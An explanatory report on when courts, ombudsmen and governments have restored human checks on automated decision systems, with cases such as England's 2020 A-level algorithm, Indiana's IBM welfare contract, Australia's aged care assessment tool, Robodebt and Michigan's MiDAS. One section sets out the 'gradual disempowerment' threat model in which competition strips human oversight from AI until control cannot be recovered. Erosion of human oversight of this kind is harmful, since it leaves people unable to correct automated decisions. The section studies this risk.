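# Conditions under which regulators restored human checks on automated systems

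## What does it mean to restore a human check on an automated system?

An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes or largely determines a decision people used to make. Governments use such systems to look for benefit fraud, flag children at risk of abuse and direct police patrols. Companies use them to screen job applicants and suspend workers' accounts. Installing one often removes a person from the process, such as the caseworker who used to read the file. Occasionally a court, an agency or another outside authority has forced an organisation to put that person back. These cases bear on whether societies can take back decisions they have handed to machines.

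### Four kinds of human check

A human check is a point at which a person with the authority and information to change an outcome can do so. In a hypothetical case, a benefits office pays a claimant, Ana, €900 a month. Its new software compares the income she reports with payroll records, counts one wage twice because her employer changed its name in March, and cuts her payment to €540. Before the office used the software, a caseworker would have seen two identical wages and phoned her. The office could put a human check in any of four places.

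Under prior review, the software only proposes the cut, and nothing happens to Ana's money until a caseworker has decided her case. With an override, the cut goes through by default, but a caseworker who spots the double wage may replace the software's result. Under review on complaint, nobody opens Ana's file until she objects, so she has to understand the letter, know that she may object, and live on €540 in the meantime. With stop power, a ministry official or an outside agency can switch off the whole system or limit its use without looking at Ana's file.

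*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by whether a decision can be made without the person. If it can't, the person is a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can only step in, the person is a switch. Prior review is a gate, while override, review on complaint and stop power are switches. The difference can be easy to miss. A caseworker who must sign before Ana's payment is cut is a gate. A caseworker who has two days to veto the cut is a switch, and Ana loses the money if the caseworker is on holiday.

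Baum and Laux argue that gates may not be safer than switches, because a person who must click "approve" on every case can do it without thinking. Rubber-stamping is human approval given without real examination or real power to disagree. If Ana's caseworker has 400 cuts to sign in an eight-hour day, she has a little over a minute for each. Baum and Laux use the word "overseer" only for someone who has been prepared for the job and is able to monitor the system and intervene. They think a switch controlled by such a person may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their argument is conceptual, so evidence is needed to show how often it holds in real offices.

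Actual laws mix the four kinds. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers people who find work through digital platforms, includes some version of each. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform's oversight staff must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. Workers can request a review and must get a written reply within two weeks. If the platform's own evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to prevent a repeat, up to abandoning the system. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

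The EU's AI Act has a similar mixture for high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard or override an output in a particular situation, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers may waive this for policing and border control. These requirements are not yet binding, and an amending law has moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

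### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is an episode in which an outside authority, or the threat of one, brings back a human check that automation had removed. For example, a tribunal might rule that a benefits office may not cut a payment until a caseworker has examined the file. If the office instead corrects the software's double counting and keeps using it, it has repaired the system. If it scraps the software, it has cancelled the system, which may or may not bring back review by caseworkers. If the city council had forbidden the purchase of the software, that would have been a ban before use, because no check would have been lost.

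Cancelling is the one most easily confused with a reversal, partly because the two can happen together. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with at least one user abandoning the system. One concerned software in Arkansas that cut disabled people's hours of home care. A beneficiary asked the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by humans. Three years later, after a state court had invalidated the algorithm, the state abandoned it, and officials had to scramble for another way to allocate care. Besides the decision to switch off the software, bringing back human assessment took people who knew how to do it.

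Those people, together with the records and procedures they need, are an organisation's fallback capacity. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that withdrawing a system doesn't restore the human skill it displaced, since experienced staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgment. Frimpong bases this mostly on older research on automation. For one of his two cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, he concedes that there is no independent account of what happened to recruiters' judgment afterwards. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

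Distinguishing between cancelling an automated system and restoring a human check leaves far fewer relevant cases. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Eighteen of these were bans or moratoria imposed before use, many of them on facial recognition. Three projects ended during development and nine after a pilot. Agencies had put the remaining 31 systems to use, and cancelled 18 of those after a government review or a legal challenge. So fewer than a third of the 61 entries look like candidates for a reversal, though the number could shift by a few depending on how one treats cases where a threat was enough. The list may also be a skewed sample, since it was built from expert tips and keyword searches. Even for the candidates, the study counted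 systems withdrawn, which does not show that people resumed the checks.

"Regulator" has to be defined broadly to cover everyone who has forced such changes, including safety agencies, data protection agencies, courts, legislatures, ombudsmen and ministers. Johnson and colleagues describe a Dutch court that stopped a government system for detecting benefit fraud, and a US Federal Trade Commission order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Ombudsmen can often only make recommendations, but they count because a public recommendation can be a threat. Ministers are harder to classify because their own department may own the system, but they count when they overrule the office that runs it.

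Journalists and campaigners are not regulators, but they often prompt action. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that were withdrawn after being used, and critical media coverage was a factor in 17 of those withdrawals. The distinction can be unclear. Oregon's human services department decided to drop an algorithm for screening child welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, but during those two weeks a US senator contacted the department with questions about racial bias. Whether the senator's inquiry amounts to the threat of an outside authority is a judgment call.

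Regulators can also loosen the rules. The United Kingdom used to generally prohibit wholly automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more of these decisions, subject to safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

### Three grades of success

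At the lowest grade of restoration, an authority such as a court, parliament or minister orders the human check. This grade is the easiest to document and the least informative.

At the second grade, the organisation puts the check into practice, with trained people who have the time and the standing to disagree with the machine. Orders don't reliably achieve this. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), noted "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions. The time to reversal, meaning the time between the start of harmful automated operation and the return of a human check, therefore continues after the order until someone is actually doing the checking. Johnson and colleagues found that when courts or agencies forced an algorithm's end, reaching the decision alone took significantly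 longer than in other cases, often several years.

The third grade is that the check changes outcomes and lasts. In Ana's office, this means wrongful cuts become rarer and a caseworker is still reading files after the next round of budget savings. A fully staffed check can fall short of this. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores altered people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, even though those people formally had the final say. The algorithm's past decisions are a further problem, because the owners never reconsidered them in most of the post-deployment withdrawals that Johnson and colleagues examined. Idaho was an exception because a legal settlement there guaranteed people their original home care budgets.

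### The competitive displacement argument

All this would interest mainly administrative lawyers were it not for an argument about where AI is heading. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contend that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI rebelling and without anyone intending it. The engine is competitive displacement, the process in which organisations that keep slower or costlier human checks lose ground to rivals that drop them. The argument goes roughly like this:

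1. Economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Citizens steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but a government also depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse.
2. AI becomes able to do more and more of this work better or more cheaply, including the work of deciding.
3. A firm that insists on strict human oversight then falls behind a firm that gives it up, perhaps to the point where it can't compete at all. States feel the same pressure from other states, in defence and in economic planning.
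4. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it. Fallback capacity starts to shrink before the automation is even complete.
5. The winners spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion in favour of more automation, which weakens the institutions that might have ordered the checks back.
6. Human influence drains out of the economy, the state and culture together, and past some point people cannot recover it.

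Kulveit and colleagues include laws that mandate human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect such laws to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and if a country adopts the rule alone, less scrupulous economies may overtake it.

Competition alone explains only why checks disappear. A catastrophe is permanent only if they also stay gone, so it matters whether they can be restored. Suppose the software in Ana's office wrongly cuts 1,000 payments a month. If a court restores prior review after six months, the damage is limited to 6,000 wrongful cuts plus the cost of rehiring caseworkers. If nobody can restore it, the damage keeps growing without limit. Losing checks is therefore less dangerous for a society that can easily restore them, because it can try automation, find out where it goes wrong and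 back out. A society that can't do this needs to be more careful about removing checks in the first place.

Other papers make the same condition explicit. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a surviving humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence and permanently lacks any realistic means to restore it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take investment so large and sustained that institutions would rationally decline to make it. The threshold's location would depend on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated and where skills were lost, and the paper leaves it as a research question. The paper also suggests that formal channels for objection can speed up disempowerment by lending legitimacy to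 further delegation. If so, human review triggered by complaints could do harm while appearing to be a safeguard.

The wider argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Studying benefits offices can't settle that dispute, but past cases can provide at least a little evidence about whether lost checks come back.

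### Five proposed conditions

A defender of the displacement argument has a ready answer to any list of past reversals, which is that they happened in sheltered places where competition hardly reached. Five conditions often come up as explanations of why regulators succeeded:

- A public body with no competitor ran the system, so it could go back to slower human decisions without losing business to a rival.
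- The victims could be identified, which gave journalists and lawyers particular people with particular losses to point to.
- A court case was possible, so someone could compel an owner who preferred to ignore its critics.
- The field moved slowly, which left time for a person to examine a decision before it did its damage.
- No foreign rival stood to gain, so a government could impose the check without fearing that it was handing another country an advantage.

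Ana's office meets all five conditions. It has no competitor, she has a letter with her name on it, she can go to a tribunal, a monthly payment can wait for a caseworker, and no foreign power profits from the delay. Because all five hold, a reversal there wouldn't show which of them had made the difference. Finding that out requires cases where one condition is missing and the others hold, and cases where a condition holds but the check never came back.

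## Are systems run by a single government body easier to reverse?

The main reason to expect public monopolies to reverse more easily is that they have no competitors. A benefits office could go back to caseworkers without losing claimants, while a bank that slowed its loan decisions by three weeks would lose applicants to other banks. A minister also has to answer for the office in parliament, and public law requires the office to stay within its powers, which gives critics grounds to challenge it. Finally, because one body runs the system for everyone, one decision can change it for everyone, and nobody has to persuade many firms to move at the same time.

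The same facts also support the opposite prediction. Claimants who can't leave can't punish the office for its mistakes, and some mistakes save it money. Suppose again that the software wrongly cuts 1,000 payments a month, each by €360, as it did Ana's. Each month's wrongful cuts then save the office €360,000 a month until someone corrects them, in addition to the salaries it no longer pays. A shop that overcharged its customers on that scale would eventually lose them. And where one decision controls the system for everyone, a single unwilling minister can keep it in place.

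A public body may also control what its overseer sees. According to Brookes, in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*, officials concealed information from the Commonwealth Ombudsman and misled the office through three years of inquiries during Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts. The Parliament of Australia has since required agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman, and widened the Ombudsman's access to their records, through the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (2024).

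Counting past cases doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Redden and colleagues' list of cancelled systems covers only public bodies, so it can't be used to compare them with private firms. Johnson and colleagues looked at both and found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems used on people who were unaware of them, which seems to count against the idea that systems run by a monopoly are easier to reverse. Individual cases can show more about the mechanism.

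### England's A-level grades, 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled that summer's exams. These included A-levels, which students in England usually take at 18 and on which universities base their offers. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, asked the exams regulator, Ofqual, to find another way to award grades and to keep the overall results close to those of previous years. For each subject, schools sent in the grade teachers thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

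For most classes, the model that Ofqual designed used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. Ofqual's technical report, which came out on results day, sets out the calculation. In outline, the share of a school's students who would receive a given grade in a given subject was:

P = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years, usually the last three. The term q is the share of this year's class expected to get it, based on their exam results at 16 and the national pattern, and p is the same prediction for the school's earlier students. The term r is the fraction of this year's class whose earlier results were on file.

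Suppose 20% of a school's past history students got an A, when their results at 16 would have predicted 22%. For this year's students, the prediction is 25%. If everyone's earlier results are on file, the school gets 20 + (25 − 22) = 23% As. In a class of 30, that means the top seven students in the ranking get an A. If the teachers had put eleven students down for an A, the four ranked eighth to eleventh get a B regardless of their own work.

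This method is unreliable in small classes, where a few past results don't predict current ones well. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' grades in classes of up to about five, and blended them with the model's results in classes of between about five and fifteen. Independent schools tend to have more small classes. Their share of entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives.

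The results came out on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, mostly by a single grade, and raised 2.2%. Ofqual had a serious argument for doing this, because the teachers' grades would have raised the share of As and A*s from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and students with cautious teachers would have lost out to students with generous ones. But four days later, on Monday 17 August, after protests and threats of legal action, Williamson and Ofqual announced that students would receive their teachers' grade, or the model's if it was higher. Scotland had already abandoned a similar model on 11 August, two days before England published its results.

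After the reversal, A-level students in England were again judged by a person who had seen their work, but that person was a teacher rather than the examiner who marks papers in a normal year. The government also gave up unusually little by dropping the model. Universities had to find extra places, and 2020 grades became harder to compare with those of other years, but the model was a stopgap for one summer, so ministers weren't losing savings they had counted on for the next decade.

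### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, did want such a saving. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with a group of companies led by IBM to modernise and largely run the process for deciding who got food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes the case in *Automating Inequality* (2018).

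Before the change, a caseworker in a county office followed each family from its first application onwards. Afterwards, people applied online or through a call centre and sent their documents to a central processing site. Software split each case into tasks and assigned each task to whichever worker was free. If a document went missing or an applicant missed a scheduled phone call, the applicant could receive a notice refusing benefits for "failure to cooperate". No worker knew the family well enough to notice that something had gone wrong. Eubanks reports that the state denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the three years before.

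The system went live in a first group of counties in October 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 by the following spring. Federal officials worried about errors and delays in food stamps, legislators from both parties heard from angry constituents, and the state demanded a correction plan from IBM. In October 2009 Daniels cancelled the contract. From early 2010 the state brought in what it called a hybrid system, region by region, which put caseworkers back in local offices where people could meet them face to face. The state kept much of the electronic filing and call-centre machinery and one of IBM's main subcontractors.

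Indiana is a less clear example than England. Much of what failed was document handling and phone queues, so it's hard to say how much of the harm came from software making decisions and how much from a badly run call centre. The state also wasn't exactly a single public body running its own system, since IBM was its contractor. Governor Daniels could end the arrangement with one decision, as the monopoly argument predicts, but the state and IBM then fought in court for about a decade over who owed whom. By the time Daniels dropped the project, it no longer looked like a bargain, so the budget was no longer a strong reason to continue.

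### Fallback capacity, a sixth condition

England reversed its decision in four days, while Indiana took more than two years from the rollout in the first counties to the return of the first caseworkers. Both had a public monopoly, so that can't explain the difference. The reason was partly political, since universities were filling their places that week and Williamson could not wait. But schools had also already submitted teachers' grades in June, so the exam boards could issue new results from data they held, without anyone having to hire or train staff.

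Indiana had moved about 1,500 state employees to a private contractor and split their cases into tasks. To bring back local casework, it had to staff offices again and give workers a procedure that rejoined the pieces of a case. Indiana was lucky that the new system had never reached the remaining 33 counties, where staff still worked in the old way. If the rollout had gone to plan, nobody in the state would have been doing the job that Indiana wanted to restore. Arkansas was in a worse position when it dropped its home care algorithm.

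None of the five usual conditions covers fallback capacity, so an organisation could meet them all and still be unable to comply quickly with an order to put people back. Fallback capacity mostly affects the second part of the time to reversal, between the decision and the day when someone is checking again. It probably affects the first part too, because a minister who has no alternative ready will be slower to switch anything off, though these cases don't show that directly.

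A public monopoly with trained staff to fall back on won't necessarily restore human checks. Australia has had both since November 2025, but its assessors still can't overrule the machine.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want publicly funded help at home first need an assessment. A trained assessor visits or phones, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm turns those answers into one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, and another assigns a priority category. The health department says this is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence (HelloCare, 2025). Either way, software largely determines how much care a person gets.

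To build the algorithm, experts looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The tool combines 11 separately validated questionnaires. Open Forum argues that their error rates compound when combined, and that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would have. Errors in different questionnaires can also cancel out, so they may not compound. A more troubling problem is that no studies have measured how well the combined assessments predict the services people go on to need.

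A departmental guide from May 2025 told assessors that they could accept or adjust the tool's result, but the department removed this override before the tool went live. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, traced the prohibition to page 37 of a user guide for assessors. Scarr, a senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, found no mention of overrides in the Aged Care Rules and said that nobody had told the committee about the ban. The Ombudsman later concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. The two findings are compatible because an official usually needs a legal power to make a decision, and rules that don't mention overrides don't grant that power. Together they suggest that the department could remove the override by rewriting guidance, while critics who want it restored need an Act of Parliament.

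What remains is review on complaint. By early June 2026 people had made 989 requests for a review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system, as reported by Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. That is nearly six times as many in about seven months, or roughly ten times the monthly rate. The department had finalised 606 of them:

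- It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132.
- Applicants withdrew 215 requests.
- It found that 102 had no legal standing.

Liao's figures leave 65 unexplained. Where reviewers either upheld or changed the decision, they changed it 59% of the time. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a strong case, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate among everyone assessed. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if volumes stayed similar, fewer than one person in a hundred has asked for a review. Many of the rest may have been content with the decision, but others may have been too ill or too tired to ask for a review.

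### A year of pressure

The automated aged care assessments drew official criticism in their first year. The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it and stressed the need for human oversight in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking for human oversight to be restored. Ageing Australia, an industry body, collected more than 150 examples of people who had received wrong outcomes.

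The government made small concessions. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, who can decline within months and whose urgent needs the tool had repeatedly missed. Later that month it changed how assessors can correct errors, but HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) judged the change insufficient. The government also added an escalation pathway for complex cases. Liao explains that assessors can use it to change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the result.

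On 2 July the Senate went further, passing a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn the tool's result. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the governing Labor party opposed it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised instead that the government would devise its own mechanism for human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking this one there.

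In a report on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and called the tool a "technological black box" (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department had failed to comply with two recommendations the Robodebt inquiry made for all automated decisions, one to explain them and offer review, the other to have a body monitor and audit them. It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

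A Senate hearing was also told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before launch, whereas the department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023. Both may be right, because the 2023 trials were of the tool's questions. The Ombudsman noted that they also involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often it assessed people wrongly, so the case against the lack of an override still rests on individual examples and on the principle that somebody should be able to fix a clear mistake.

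The main recommendation was a law that would let the officials who make assessment decisions replace the tool's outcome with their own decision when that outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due in the first half of 2027.

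### Why there is still no override

Lack of staff doesn't explain why assessors can't override the system. The department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to assessment organisations in December 2024, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the Australian National Audit Office. Most assessments take place face to face, the department told The Weekly SOURCE, so a trained person has usually spoken to the applicant in person and has the information a human check requires. That person lacks only the authority. Writing up reasons for an override would take some time, which matters because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, but it's a far smaller job than Indiana's.

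Money is the more likely obstacle. The department has said that aged care funding is limited, and the Senate's bill would let assessors change the tool's results only in the person's favour. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that assessors could step in if the tool had under-identified someone's needs or priority. Every override would therefore mean more money for that person or an earlier place in the queue. For example, if a budget of $2 million supported 100 people at $20,000 each, and assessors raised the funding of 20 of them by $5,000 each, the government would have to find another $100,000 or leave five people, whom the assessors never meet, without support.

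That is a real cost, but it concerns total spending and does not show that the algorithm is better than an assessor at choosing who should get the money. If assessors mostly override in cases like motor neurone disease, where the tool misses something obvious, the same budget could do more good with overrides, even if some people wait longer. A government worried only about total spending could let assessors lower funding as well as raise it, or give each assessment organisation a fixed amount to spend on exceptions.

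The government also defends standardisation as a way to allocate support consistently and equitably. This argument, much like the one Ofqual made in 2020, has some merit. Experts disagree even when they use good tools, and two people with the same needs shouldn't receive different amounts because one had a more lenient assessor. But a standard tool can be consistently wrong about a particular disease. Assessors who override it could have to record their reasons, and auditors could look for those who do so far more often than their colleagues. The department's own guidance from May 2025 is the best evidence that consistency and discretion are compatible, because it combined a standard tool with the freedom to adjust the result.

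It's hard to tell from outside which motive matters more. The concessions so far fit either one, since each covers a limited group and leaves the general rule unchanged. But cost better explains why Australia has differed from the other two cases. The British government gave up on consistency in four days, when doing so meant a single year of inflated grades. Indiana's governor gave up on automation after it no longer seemed to save money. In Australia, a general override would increase spending every year, for an aging population.

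If that's right, the absence of a competitor matters less than it first appears to. A public body can't lose customers to a rival, but budget pressure can discourage slower or more generous human decisions in much the same way. A single government body can, however, change course quickly once the person in charge wants to. Williamson and Daniels had that power and used it. In Australia, the Senate, the Ombudsman and the human rights commissioners have all pressed for human oversight, but none of them can order the department to restore it.

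## How do identifiable victims and court cases bring about a reversal?

Unlike an ombudsman, a court can order a department to change course, but only if someone brings a case, and usually that person must have suffered a loss themselves. Identifiable victims and the possibility of a court case are therefore hard to treat as separate conditions.

A lawsuit can force a system's owner to disclose how the system works, which outsiders may have no other way of finding out. Journalists can interview a victim and later report on documents from the lawsuit. Their stories bring more victims to the lawyers, and a larger group is harder to dismiss as a few people who filled in a form wrongly.

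Harm spread thinly over many people seldom produces identifiable victims or court cases. Suppose two automated systems each cost the public €2 million, one by wrongly taking €4,000 from each of 500 people and the other by overcharging a million people by €2. Some of the 500 will see a lawyer, but hardly any of the million will notice the loss. A class action, in which one claimant sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, can pool small losses, but it still needs at least one person who knows about theirs. Sometimes the victims have no way of knowing. For example, if screening software wrongly rejects 300 of 10,000 job applicants, those 300 get the same email as the thousands whom a recruiter would have turned down anyway.

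The law can make up for a lack of identifiable victims by letting organisations sue. In 2020 civil society groups persuaded a Dutch court to stop SyRI, the government's system for detecting benefit fraud, without having to identify anyone it had wrongly flagged.

### How much does sympathy matter?

A common explanation of why victims matter is what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, the supposed tendency of people to do more for one named person than for many anonymous ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

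Later research found a much smaller effect or none. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reran parts of the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, so it wasn't an exact repeat, but the paper also reports signs that journals had favoured positive results in the earlier studies.

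The legal reason for expecting identifiable victims to matter is stronger than the psychological one. A court case needs a claimant, whether or not the judge feels more sympathy for a named person. The experimental results would be a serious problem for the theory if reversals depended on the public caring more about one victim than about a statistic. But the experiments measured small gifts by strangers, which are a poor guide to what an editor will print or when a minister will give in.

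### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office gave the welfare agency, Centrelink, figures for income over a whole year. When those figures didn't match the earnings a person had reported, Centrelink staff used to investigate, getting pay records from the employer if necessary, before deciding that the person owed money.

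Robodebt removed most of that work. BTW Media describes a manual version that began in 2015 and an online one that followed in 2016. Recipients now had to enter their old pay details themselves or get records from former employers. If they didn't, the system could use an average instead. Staff had used averages before, but not on this scale. Information Age explains that the method divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

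Under simplified benefit rates, a hypothetical student named Tom is entitled to A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100. For the first 13 fortnights of the year he has no job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight. He then finds work at A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. His income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.

The software divides that by 26 and treats Tom as if he had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he was unemployed. On that income his benefit would have been:

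$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

It therefore counts $450 of each payment as a mistake and bills Tom for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although he owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people claim benefits because they don't.

About 526,000 people received debt notices under Australia's Robodebt scheme. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the social services department warned in January and February 2015 that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging to calculate people's entitlements. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, but the government kept it for another three years.

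Throughout those years, Robodebt had identifiable victims who could appeal to a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier ruled against averaging numerous times. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The first tier didn't publish its decisions, and the department could accept a loss there instead of appealing to a higher tier, where a second defeat would have been public. Appeals helped some of the people who made them, but the software kept sending bills to everyone else.

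Centrelink claimed that Deanna Amato owed $2,754, but it had been writing to an old address, and she found out only when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019. As the hearing approached, Centrelink wiped the debt, according to InnovationAus. Her actual debt, recalculated from her real pay, was $1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. Wiping a debt can end a lawsuit by leaving nothing to argue about. Centrelink had already wiped Madeleine Masterton's debt in an earlier test case, but Amato's lawyers continued with her case after her debt was wiped.

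In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the government confirmed it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the court challenges. On 25 November the government conceded that Amato's debt had been unlawful, and the court made its orders two days later. In those orders, quoted by Information Age, the court called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The government's only evidence was an average over a year, which does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

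This was a reversal because somebody now had to find further evidence before Centrelink could demand money. Averaging would stay in the process alongside additional "proof points", The Conversation reported at the time. The reversal came more than three years after the online system launched. The court case took only months, so most of the delay came before anyone had a case that the government couldn't quietly settle.

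Repayment took much longer. In November 2020 the Australian government settled a class action by agreeing to repay $751 million in unlawful debts and add $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. Its July 2023 report made 56 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them, some only in principle. In its formal response, the government acknowledged the commission's finding that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did.

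The inquiry also uncovered evidence that the first settlement hadn't taken into account, which led the claimants to appeal in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. With about 125,000 registered claimants, that is an average of $3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

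Despite the size of that bill, another department, aged care, failed to follow two of the commission's recommendations.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis (University of Michigan, 2024). In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud.

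One of the system's methods resembled Robodebt's. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for only part of that time could appear to have hidden income. The agency then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account. People who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to log in, and if they didn't answer within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud by default. The agency demanded the money back, with penalties of up to four times the amount.

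MiDAS had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found that 93% of the cases it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that no human had reviewed those findings. A fuller review, reported in Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), found that 85% of the 40,195 cases the software had decided alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much they helped, but the 44% error rate shows that involving them at some point was not nearly enough to prevent wrong findings.

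The United Auto Workers union and several accused claimants sued in federal court in 2015. That August, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own, as it had for 22 months. Appeals and press reports were also mounting, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. But Michigan fits the definition of a reversal unusually well, because the agency kept the software and restored human review. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that between January 2020 and December 2022 the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals in MiDAS and closed nearly all of them after a manual review. In 2023 the agency announced that it would replace the system.

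Compensation again took far longer than the reversal. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their money without due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a fair hearing. The case began in 2015, but the state's supreme court did not confirm until 2022 that claimants could get damages for such a violation. Michigan then settled for $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022), and the judge gave final approval in January 2024.

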